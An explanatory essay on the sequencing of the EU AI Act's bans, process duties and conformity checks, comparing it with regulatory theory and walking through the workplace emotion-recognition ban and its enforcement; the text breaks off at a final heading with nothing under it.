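# Banning first and regulating in detail later: the order of AI rules compared with chemicals, medical devices and data protection

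## Bans, process duties and conformity checks, and the dates on which they start

A law on a new technology rarely takes effect all at once. Some rules start within months and others years later, when companies have had time to adapt and there are authorities to check on them. Legislators can begin with flat bans, duties to assess and report risk, or checks against technical standards. Their choice determines what regulators do and what they can see in the first years.

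The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a prominent current example of banning first and regulating in detail later. Its first bans began in February 2025, but most of its detailed requirements for sensitive uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply before December 2027. Legislators chose different orders for chemicals, medical devices and personal data. Comparing these cases can help assess whether early bans or early process duties leave public institutions better prepared for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

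### Three kinds of rule

A bright-line ban forbids a defined practice outright, so applying it takes little judgement. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, employers may not use AI to recognise their workers' emotions. An inspector who finds such a system in an ordinary office does not have to weigh its accuracy against its benefits. The Act's bans vary in how clear-cut they are, though. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, points out that many have detailed qualifications and exceptions.

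One of the newest bans shows how far a ban can drift from a bright line. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has forbidden AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system built for that purpose is plainly illegal. But the ban also covers other systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. That phrase is an open-ended norm, a legal test whose content authorities and courts settle case by case. (Legal writers call such a test a "standard", which invites confusion with technical standards, a different thing altogether.)

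A process duty requires a company to do something on an ongoing basis, such as assess risks, keep records or test its product, without forbidding the product. The AI Act places such duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, as large language models do. According to Smuha, every such developer must maintain technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Incident reporting is also a data duty, meaning a process duty that mainly produces information for the regulator. A company can assess its risks thoroughly without giving the regulator any such information.

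In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. In the AI Act, this applies to high-risk AI systems. These systems are permitted, but they either serve a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or detecting exam fraud, or are part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a toy or a medical device.

In a negotiating draft, the Council of the EU (2022), which represents the member states' governments, set out two procedures for the conformity check. In one, the provider itself verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. In the other, a notified body examines the same material. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated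 to carry out conformity assessments. It can get access to training and test data, and can demand further tests or run its own. It may ask for the source code only when other means have proved insufficient. It then issues a certificate or refuses it with reasons. If it refuses because the training data fell short, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Emotion recognition is also listed in Annex III, so it is illegal in one setting and subject to a check in another.

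Both procedures rely on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. Those who follow them are presumed to comply. Under the Council's draft, a provider that applied no such standard had to describe in detail how it met the requirements by other means. Unlike bans, conformity checks cannot run as intended until committees have written the standards and governments have designated the assessors.

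### Four dates that are easy to confuse

When people say that a law has "come into force", they may mean any of four things. Entry into force is the day the text becomes law. For the AI Act that was 1 August 2024, and almost nothing changed for companies that day. The application date is the day a particular duty or ban starts to bind, and it can differ between articles.

The enforcement date is the day from which an authority can investigate and penalise breaches. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the legislators delayed the article on fining those developers until 2 August 2026. The bans also applied before any authority could impose the Act's fines for breaking them.

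Grandfathering exempts products already on the market from new rules, either for a time or until the products are changed. For many high-risk AI systems, the exemption has no end date. Under the European Union's amending Regulation, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the market. If that happened before the high-risk rules apply, the provider can keep selling further units without new certification until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that a company launches for private employers in November 2027, and never significantly redesigns, could stay outside the high-risk rules permanently.

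Grandfathering does not exempt anyone from the bans. How much it matters for AI depends on what counts as a significant change, since developers update software far more often than toymakers redesign toys.

### The AI Act's calendar

The table's original dates come from *Article 113*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, and its current dates come from the amending Regulation. The enforcement entry follows the timeline in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

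| What starts | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, general provisions and AI literacy duty | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies, governance and penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General application; start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but without the high-risk rules |
| Added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
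| Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending Regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have begun. The Parliament's briefing gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which does not match the Regulation's text. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late.

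The delay made the Act much more of a "bans first" law than its drafters had planned. The gap between the first bans and the Annex III rules grew from 18 months to 34, and the gap between the first bans and the rules for Annex I products grew from 30 months to 42.

The AI Act only roughly puts bans first, so it is not a clean test of early bans against early duties. The European Commission's *First rules of the Artificial Intelligence Act are now applicable* (2025), a notice from the day the bans began, lists AI literacy among the rules starting that day. This process duty required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood the technology well enough. The duties for general-purpose models, which are among the most demanding process duties in the Act, followed only six months later. The legislators left the rules for high-risk systems until last. Those rules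 combine conformity checks with further process duties, such as running a risk-management system and keeping logs.

The EU has since weakened the literacy duty, after companies told legislators that a strict obligation did not suit every firm and especially burdened smaller ones. Since July 2026 companies have only had to "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The Regulation that made this change also lengthened the EU's list of bans and postponed many other process duties.

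### How the bans came to start early

The European Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, had no early start for bans. Under Article 85, the regulation was to apply 24 months after entry into force, except for the rules on notified bodies and governance, which were to apply after three months, and the article on penalties, which was to apply after twelve. The rules setting up the authorities would therefore have applied 21 months before the bans, and the penalties a year before them. In the final Act, the bans applied six months before the chapters on governance and penalties.

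The change does not seem to have come from the European Parliament, at least not from its formal position. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022), a batch of draft compromise amendments, raised the maximum fixed fine for banned practices from €30 million to €40 million but kept the Commission's start dates. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, contains more than 700 amendments, none of which changes the article on start dates.

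The early start appears in accounts of the political deal the institutions reached in December 2023. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that the bans would apply six months after publication, and the rules on foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) and conformity assessment bodies six months after that. Wikborg Rein, a Norwegian law firm, relayed a Commission press release with a similar schedule of six months for the bans, twelve for general-purpose AI and two years for the rest. The Commission also planned an "AI Pact", under which developers would voluntarily take on key obligations before the rules applied. It is unclear who asked for the bans to come first.

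In March 2024, the schedule was still set in months from the Act's entry into force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), from that month, put the start of the bans in December 2024, on the assumption that the Act would enter into force in May or June. It entered into force in August, so the bans moved to February 2025. The final text sets calendar dates, so changing one now requires a new law.

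*Recital 179*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the official reasons. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles of an EU law.) One reason is that the legislators considered the risk from these practices unacceptable and saw no case for tolerating it until 2026. They conceded that the bans would have their full effect only once governance and enforcement were in place, but expected them to affect "other procedures, such as in civil law" in the meantime.

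The recital gives no further detail, but the likely route is through the ordinary courts. In many legal systems, a person harmed by a forbidden practice can rely on the breach when claiming damages or seeking an injunction, and a customer may be able to get out of a contract for something the law forbids. A judge can decide either case without waiting for a regulator. How well this works depends on national law and on whether victims find out that the practice was used on them.

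The legislators justified the early bans by the severity of the risks, and the early process duties for general-purpose models by the rapid pace of technical progress and adoption. They set the rules on notified bodies and governance to apply from August 2025 so that the infrastructure would be operational a year later. They did not argue that early bans would also train or equip the authorities, and Recital 179 leaves open whether the bans have that effect.

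### What it means for an institution to be prepared

"Prepared" is vague unless it is defined by things someone could check. The four that seem to matter most are legal powers, staff, information and the ability to revise the rules.

Legal powers are the easiest to verify because they are in the statute. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, can order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems and to retain documents. It can also carry out inspections, make a company's promises binding, and impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

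Powers have little effect without staff to use them. The legislators wrote in a recital of the same Regulation that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. They gave no number, so evidence on staffing has to come from headcounts and budgets.

Information means knowing which systems are in use, what they can do and what has gone wrong with them. Bans and data duties differ most in how much of this they give the regulator. A company that obeys a ban has nothing to report, and one that breaks it has good reason to hide that, so a regulator with only bans to enforce relies on complaints, journalists and its own inspections. Data duties give the regulator regular test results and incident reports, but these help only if it has people who can interpret them, and they depend on what companies choose to look for.

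The ability to revise rules matters more for AI than for most products, because the technology can make a text outdated while legislators are still negotiating it. The 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. According to Smuha, the spread of generative AI after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed the EU to add them. Smuha also notes that the Act lets the EU update the annexes listing high-risk uses and products, but has no such mechanism for the list of bans. When "nudification" apps spread, the EU needed a full amending Regulation to outlaw them, and the new bans began to apply 22 months after the first ones.

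## What theory says about banning first and waiting on the rest

Economists and legal scholars have studied the order and timing of rules for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Their models imply no fixed order for bans, process duties and conformity checks. The best order depends on facts such as how often people will use a rule before technology outdates it, and whether anyone can find out about a harm without first letting it happen.

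### When a precise rule is worth writing

Drivers know in advance what a rule such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour requires, but a court decides afterwards whether they met an open-ended norm such as a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to create because legislators must work out its content beforehand, while an open-ended norm usually costs more to use because each driver must interpret it before acting and each judge must do so again.

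Let C_r and C_s be the costs of writing a rule and an open-ended norm, and c_r and c_s the costs of applying each to a single case. (The "s" is for "standard", the usual legal term.) Over n cases the rule costs C_r + n × c_r in total, and the norm costs C_s + n × c_s. The rule is therefore cheaper when

n > (C_r − C_s) / (c_s − c_r)

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a norm costs 20 to write and 5 per case to apply. The rule costs 80 more at the start and saves 4 per case, so it breaks even at 20 cases.

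At ten cases a year, the rule takes two years to match the norm's total cost. If technology outdates the rule after 18 months, it will have covered only 15 cases, at a total cost of 115, against 95 for the norm. The legislature then has to pay for a new rule, whereas a word like "reasonable" can stay in the statute. A short-lived rule can still be cheaper if cases are frequent. At 40 cases a year, it would cover 60 cases in those 18 months and cost 160, half as much as the norm.

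Kaplow counts the burden on people deciding how to act, so "cases" here include those decisions as well as lawsuits. A ban on emotion recognition at work concerns every employer and every company that sells such software, so it involves many cases. Duties for the most advanced AI models concern only a handful of developers. Under Kaplow's model, the argument for precision is therefore stronger for the workplace ban than for the developers' duties.

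Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what a rule means for something they plan to do. A norm whose content is settled only after they act guides them less well. This matters most for small firms that cannot afford to ask a lawyer.

The model compares precise law with open-ended law, not bans with process duties. A process duty can be precise ("report serious incidents within 15 days") or open-ended ("keep risks acceptable"). So can a ban, and the AI Act's newest one includes an open-ended qualification about "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Each such qualification shifts some of the work of deciding what the law requires from the legislature to the companies and courts that have to apply it.

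The legislature must also be able to work out the right content for a rule at the start, and for a new technology the evidence it needs may not exist, however much it spends. Data duties can help by producing incident reports and test results. If these cut the cost of writing the rule from 100 to 60, the rule breaks even at 10 cases instead of 20. This is a reason to collect data before writing detailed requirements, but a weak one for a practice that legislators would forbid whatever the data showed.

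### The value of waiting, and what it takes to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain. Development is difficult or impossible to reverse, so preserving the area for now keeps both choices open. If better information is coming, keeping both choices open is itself valuable. Decision-makers who ignore that value will develop too readily, even if they are indifferent to risk.

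In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that can postpone building a factory holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it commits the money. It should therefore wait until the expected return exceeds the cost by at least the value of that option.

Whether this reasoning supports acting early or waiting depends on which losses are permanent. It can support an early ban, because a legislature can lift a ban later but cannot undo every harm. It can also support delaying expensive duties, because companies cannot recover what they spend on complying with a badly designed requirement.

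Waiting also has to produce information, or it gains nothing. A two-period example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An activity yields a benefit of 10 in each period. It has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and if it is, it does 80 of damage in each period the law allows it. A data duty costs 1 and reveals at the end of period one whether the activity is harmful.

If the regulator allows the activity without learning anything, the expected result in each period is 10 − (0.2 × 80), or −6. If it learns before period two whether the activity is harmful, it can ban or allow it accordingly. The activity has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless and yielding 10, so the expected result in period two is 8.

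| Policy in period one | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, no data duty | −6 | −6 | −12 |
| Ban, no data duty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permit, with data duty | −7 | +8 | +1 |
| Ban, with data duty, if tests can reveal the harm | −1 | +8 | +7 |
| Ban, with data duty, if only real use can reveal it | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A ban with a data duty is the best policy if tests can reveal the harm. If only real use can reveal it, this policy is slightly worse than a ban alone, because the regulator pays for a data duty that produces nothing and has no grounds for lifting the ban. Permission with data is then the best policy, because the regulator accepts an expected loss in period one to learn what to do in period two.

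That lead is narrow, because if the chance of harm is 22 per cent instead of 20, permission with data gives −0.8 and the ban alone wins. Lasting damage changes the result far more. If a harmful activity still does 80 of damage in period two after the regulator stops it, as a pollutant might if it stays in the soil, permission with data falls from +1 to −15. Below a 12.5 per cent chance of harm, however, the expected result of period one is positive, and permission with data beats a ban with data even when tests would work.

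A regulator may also have options in between, such as a supervised trial at a tenth of the normal scale. If that trial were enough to reveal the truth, the expected loss in period one would fall to 0.6 and the total would be +6.4, close to the result for a ban with tests.

Whether an AI system must be deployed before people can learn about its harms depends on the harm. Developers can test before release whether a model helps people break into computer systems, but they can learn much less from such tests about how years of automated emotion recognition would affect relations between employers and staff. An early ban on emotion recognition at work therefore prevents the collection of some evidence that could justify lifting the ban. Legislators may accept that, particularly if they object to the practice as a violation of dignity and would not permit it even if it worked well.

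### Knowledge comes late and control gets harder

The two-period example assumes that a regulator who discovers a harm can stop it. David Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, explained why this is often false, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma of control. While a technology is young, society can change its course fairly easily but knows too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much of the economy relies on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

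To add the dilemma to the example, suppose that the industry has a 50 per cent chance of blocking the ban in period two when the data show harm. The value of permission with data then falls from +1 to −6. A chance of about 7 per cent is enough to eliminate its advantage over a ban alone.

Bans can be hard to reverse too. If the legislature fails half the time to lift a ban on an activity that tests show is harmless, the total for a ban with data falls from +7 to +3. That is still the best result in the example. Such failures are a real possibility under the AI Act, which has no quick procedure for changing its list of bans.

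Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct, and continuing to look for signs of error. He did not conclude that society should forbid new technologies until it understands them. Continuing data duties and bans with a review date both fit his advice well.

Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when benefits arrive and so how costs and benefits fall on different private groups, citizens and officials. When the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, for example, employers and software companies gained time, while job applicants had to wait longer for protection.

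Gersen and Posner focus mainly on "timing rules", the constitutional and legislative restrictions on when lawmakers and regulators may act. They note that these restrictions are ubiquitous but that legal scholars have given them little attention. They think timing rules can improve deliberation and reduce "agency problems", in which representatives serve their own interests instead of those of the people they represent.

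Politicians who pass strict requirements with a distant start date can take credit for strictness at once, while their successors face the companies' complaints and can postpone the requirements further. An early start date makes this harder, for process duties as much as for bans, because the public can see sooner whether the law works.

### Making companies do the planning

Regulators who know too little to write a good rule can require companies to work out the details themselves. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify regulation by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator steps in. A regulator can prescribe how the company acts, for instance by requiring a particular technology, or it can limit results, such as emissions. It can also step in at the planning stage and require the company to identify hazards, choose controls, monitor whether they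 work and fix those that fail. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and it includes many of the AI Act's process duties. A bright-line ban is closer to prescribing how a company acts.

One of their cases is food safety. American inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a poor way to detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at every stage of processing. Each plant has to identify the points where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, check that it stays within the limits and keep records. It does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate.

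Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to do relatively well under two conditions. First, companies differ from each other, or their technology keeps changing, so no single prescribed method would suit them all. Second, the regulator cannot easily measure the harm or benefit to society. If it can, limits on results will generally be cheaper. AI seems to meet both conditions. Developers change their methods from one model to the next, and agencies have no instrument that measures the manipulation or discrimination a model causes the way a sensor measures smoke.

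The companies still need a reason to plan well. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and a 90 per cent chance that it will reveal nothing useful. Planning is therefore worth $100,000 to the company, which will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. If planning costs $150,000, the company will do it only if it expects a penalty of more than $50,000 for refusing.

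Planning does not guarantee action, either. If a company finds a safety measure that would benefit the public but lose the company money, it will shelve the measure unless it expects a larger penalty for doing so. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce their use and to have state-authorised planners certify the plans, but it does not require them to carry the plans out. A duty to assess the risks of an AI system could fail in the same way without a duty to reduce those risks.

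Management-based duties are also a lot of work for the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the regulator must get involved at several stages of production and judge what counts as good management, which is often ambiguous. An agency that starts with these duties therefore needs capable staff early. This need could be a drawback, or it could push a government to hire them.

### First steps that make later steps possible

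Research on climate policy offers a theory of how one measure can make the next easier to adopt. Many economists think governments should put a price on carbon emissions, but most governments began with subsidies and technology requirements. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of how these early measures can lead to stricter policy and illustrates it with Germany and California. Their earlier paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), sets out the details.

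In their model, four kinds of barrier can hold back strict policy: high costs, established industries' stake in the status quo, weak institutions, and free-riding by other countries. An early measure is useful if it lowers one of these barriers without raising another. They call a series of policies a "ratcheting-up sequence" if the effects of the first policy make a stricter one possible.

Germany's support for renewable energy is their main example. In 2000 solar power needed a subsidy of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Guaranteed prices gave manufacturers a protected market in which to learn, and costs fell steeply. The policy also created a group of new manufacturers and investors who wanted it to continue. Germany had aimed to get 20 per cent of its electricity from renewables by 2020. It later raised that target to 30 per cent and added a goal of at least 80 per cent by 2050.

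Under this sequence, the electricity surcharge that paid for the subsidies rose from €35.9 to €52.7 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013, and the public outcry led to reforms. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies had full or partial exemptions from the surcharge. Pahle and colleagues warn that subsidies are generally difficult to reverse, so a poor first step can lock a country into a bad policy.

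*Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that the first steps in climate policy are in some ways the hardest. Climate policy threatens powerful industries before it has strong interest groups on its side, so early measures should generally aim to build up supporters and win over opponents.

A ban gives few people a reason to support the law. The people it protects often do not know that they have benefited, and companies that comply just stop doing something. Process duties, by contrast, create work for compliance departments, auditors and model testers, and conformity checks provide notified bodies with income from certificates. These groups have reasons to support the law, but also to defend procedures that achieve nothing, which is the kind of lock-in that worries economists.

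A sequence of policies can still include early bans. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release on the 2018 article, discusses Germany's plans to close coal plants and recommends linking the near-term closure of a few gigawatts by regulation to a higher carbon price in the following decade. The higher price would ensure that the closures had a lasting effect on overall emissions. The AI equivalent would be an early ban on one harmful use, followed by broader duties that stop developers from achieving much the same thing in a slightly different way.

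The evidence for sequencing is fairly broad, but it does not prove that first steps cause later ones. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) found a consistent pattern of sequencing towards carbon pricing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. Countries might follow this order simply because easy measures come first everywhere. For a causal claim, Pahle and colleagues would require evidence that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to show.

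It is still a useful test for the AI Act. Delays in writing technical standards and appointing national authorities held up the high-risk rules. A ban on emotion recognition at work does not help a committee write a standard, so it is hard to see how the early bans could have sped up the standards. They might, though, have given governments a reason to appoint authorities sooner.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

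In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a sequence for regulating frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Governments would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers did this, while governments urgently built up the regulators' expertise. The law would gradually become more specific as good practices emerged.

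A regulator could, for example, require a "safety case" before a developer releases a new system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues would make a few requirements specific from the start, such as the categories of information developers must report about their models. They would leave duties to prevent misuse more abstract, because the best techniques are likely to change.

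The proposal fits Kaplow's model because there are few frontier developers, detailed rules for them would be expensive to write and might not last long, and a broad principle can still apply when techniques change. The proposal also places duties to provide data near the beginning, since regulators cannot judge how developers apply a principle without information from them.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are still immature, and that the developers are best placed to improve these practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information. Finally, they assume that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than prescribe them, and that the companies are rich enough to cope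 with legal uncertainty.

Much depends on two of these assumptions. The first is that developers' interests match the public's. If they differ, it may be unwise to let developers decide how to satisfy a vague principle. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that companies can also game detailed rules, and they do not think the conflict of interest clearly favours either approach. The second assumption is that a regulator short of expertise can judge a safety case. They argue that judging is significantly easier than prescribing, and that regulators can consult outside experts. If that is too optimistic, developers will in practice decide what counts as "acceptable" risk.

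According to Schuett and colleagues, American regulation of nuclear power followed the opposite order. It largely began with concrete rules developed by in-house experts and later became more principle-based. They think rules may be the better start when good safety measures already exist, when people outside the leading companies can improve on those measures, and when legal certainty is a central aim. Rules for frontier AI could include caps on computing power or a list of capabilities that models must not have, which is a set of bans. They do not think the conditions for such a rules-heavy approach currently hold.

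Their proposal covers only the most advanced systems, and they want a lighter approach for the vast majority of AI, so it is not a general case against banning first. An employer who buys software to monitor workers' emotions poses a different problem from a developer whose next model may have abilities that no one has yet observed. A legislature can ban the software and give the developer open-ended duties in the same year without contradicting itself.

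### What early bans can do that duties cannot

Supporters of early bans can accept most of this and still reasonably reply that some bans take little work to write. If a legislature can describe a practice clearly and already knows that it is unacceptable, it does not need the research that makes precise rules expensive. In the invented example from Kaplow's model, a rule that costs 30 to write instead of 100 pays for itself by the third case instead of after twenty. Even a technology that changes every 18 months is unlikely to make the rule outdated before then.

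A clear ban also discourages development, because investors can see that a product has no lawful market and a company's own lawyers can stop a project without waiting for guidance. Calls for international "red lines" on AI rely partly on this effect. The effect is weaker when companies expect no enforcement, as in the six months before the AI Act's fines became available. But a firm planning a product that would take two years to develop still had to assume that the fines would be in place by launch.

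The best reason for acting early is political. Pahle and colleagues note that policies often burden a few groups heavily while helping everyone else only a little, so opponents organize more easily than supporters. A ban passed before an industry exists largely avoids this problem because there are no factories to close, no employees to lay off and no customers who depend on the product. A few years later, the same ban could face all three. In the two-period example, a modest chance that the industry could block a later ban was enough to make permission a mistake.

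The argument for banning early is weaker than it looks for practices that hardly anyone wanted to sell. Bans on these practices pass easily because they cost companies little, but for the same reason they prevent little investment. Supporters who claim that an early ban prevented an industry from forming need evidence that companies were developing the product or planned to. Bans on uses that are already common could achieve more, but they face the opposition that early action is supposed to avoid.

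A ban by itself also doesn't provide the data that made the difference between 0 and +7 in the example. Legislators can try to get both the ban and the data by adding a duty to collect and report it. For AI-generated intimate images, for instance, they could require providers to test how often users get past their safeguards and to report the results. The regulator would then learn how well the safeguards work without waiting for victims to complain.

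## How the AI Act's early bans take effect

The AI Act's first eight bans have bound companies and public bodies since 2 February 2025. For the next 18 months, authorities lacked the Act's powers to investigate breaches. Any effect the bans had in that time came from firms reading and obeying them, or from someone threatening to go to court.

### Eight practices and their conditions

Article 5 forbids anyone to sell, supply or use AI systems for eight practices. The table condenses an overview from *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2025). "Biometric data" here means measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or typing.

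| Practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Must distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same conditions |
| Social scoring | Must lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate or based on data from an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
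| Building facial recognition databases by scraping images | Only untargeted scraping, from the internet or security cameras |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses exempt |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data exempt |
| Identifying people remotely in public places in real time, for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and prevention of specific threats, exempt |

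Only some of the early bans come close to being clear-cut rules. To apply the ban on manipulation, an authority has to show that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, that this distorted someone's behaviour, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow. It also has to show a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. It does not have to prove that the company intended harm.

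The ban on scraping facial images is easier to apply, but it covers only creating or expanding a database. A company that finished collecting its images by January 2025 does not break the AI Act by keeping them. The Commission considers that data protection law already made it unlawful to scrape the images or use such a database, so the ban may have added less than it seems to.

Police who use an exception to the ban on real-time identification need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and they must notify regulators of each use. National authorities and the Commission report on these uses every year. The other seven bans produce no regular information of this kind, and the reports on real-time identification cover only permitted uses.

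The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, they have been available in all the EU's official languages only since 29 July 2025. A small firm without an English-speaking lawyer may therefore have been subject to the bans for nearly six months before it could read the guidelines.

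The Commission also wrote that applying Article 5 "will require a case-by-case assessment". Lawyers usually describe open-ended norms this way, but even one of the bans that looks most like a bright-line rule requires such an assessment in practice.

### Emotion recognition at work, step by step

If a call centre bought software that flags angry voices on calls, an inspector would first check what the software infers. Under the guidelines, inferring that a person is happy counts as emotion recognition, but merely detecting a smile does not. Tiredness and pain count as physical states, so the ban does not cover software that warns a driver who is falling asleep. A vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude".

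The inspector then has to check what kind of data the software uses. The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it as covering only systems that infer emotions from such data, to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Under this reading, the ban covers software that infers employees' mood from how they type, but not from the words in their messages, though an employee might well find the two equally intrusive. A court could reject this reading, because the guidelines are only the Commission's opinion.

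The call centre may track its customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with difficult calls, but not its employees' anger. A recording contains both voices, so the inspector would need to find out how the software separates them and what the managers see. Job applicants, staff on probation, volunteers and people working from home all count as being at work.

The Commission accepts a further use that Article 5 does not mention. An employer may use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if nobody in human resources sees the results and they cannot affect promotion or anything else in the working relationship. Whether a company meets these conditions depends on who has access to which files, and that access can change after an inspection.

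Despite the exceptions for medical and safety reasons, software that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains illegal, and so does general monitoring of stress. But an employer may measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machines if this is strictly necessary and proportionate and no less intrusive method would work. Protecting property against theft does not count as a safety reason.

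Some systems record employees unintentionally. For example, a stadium that uses cameras to spot aggressive spectators will inevitably film its security guards too. The Commission regards this as outside the ban because the employees are not the target, but it expects the stadium to have safeguards that protect them from harm.

Most cases are clear. A supermarket that films its cashiers to check whether they look happy is breaking the law under any interpretation. Training tools, wellbeing software and text analysis require more judgement, which gives vendors an incentive to design products in those categories.

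In the guidelines, the Commission also asks authorities to read the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines and intrudes most on the freedoms of others. Yet it asks them to read "emotion" and "workplace" broadly and the medical and safety exception narrowly. A company in a borderline case can therefore find support in the guidelines both for and against applying the ban.

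### From a complaint to a fine

Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale or in use. The complainant need not be a victim. An authority can also act without a complaint. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it may then monitor remotely, obtain the provider's documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections, and impose penalties.

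A call-centre employee who wants to report emotion recognition at work first has to find the right authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how two countries planned to divide enforcement of the bans. France planned to give its data protection authority the ban on emotion recognition and four others, and to give the bans on manipulation and exploitation to its broadcasting regulator and its consumer protection directorate. Ireland's bill of February 2026 would give the ban on emotion recognition at work to the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes, and other bans to the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection authority.

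Splitting enforcement among existing regulators makes some sense, because an employment inspector, for example, knows how offices work and already receives employees' complaints. But several small teams must then each learn enough about AI to read a vendor's documentation, and they may interpret the same ban differently.

If the vendor built the software on its own general-purpose model, the case goes to the AI Office in Brussels instead. Cases about AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines also go there. Few employees would know which model their employer's software runs on.

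When a case affects other countries, the national authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in those countries. The Commission can then decide whether the system falls under a ban, so that a product is not illegal in one member state while on sale in another.

The maximum fine for breaking one of the bans is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €140 million. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its authorities can fine public bodies. This is a serious limitation for the ban on real-time identification, which mostly concerns the police.

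### When enforcement began

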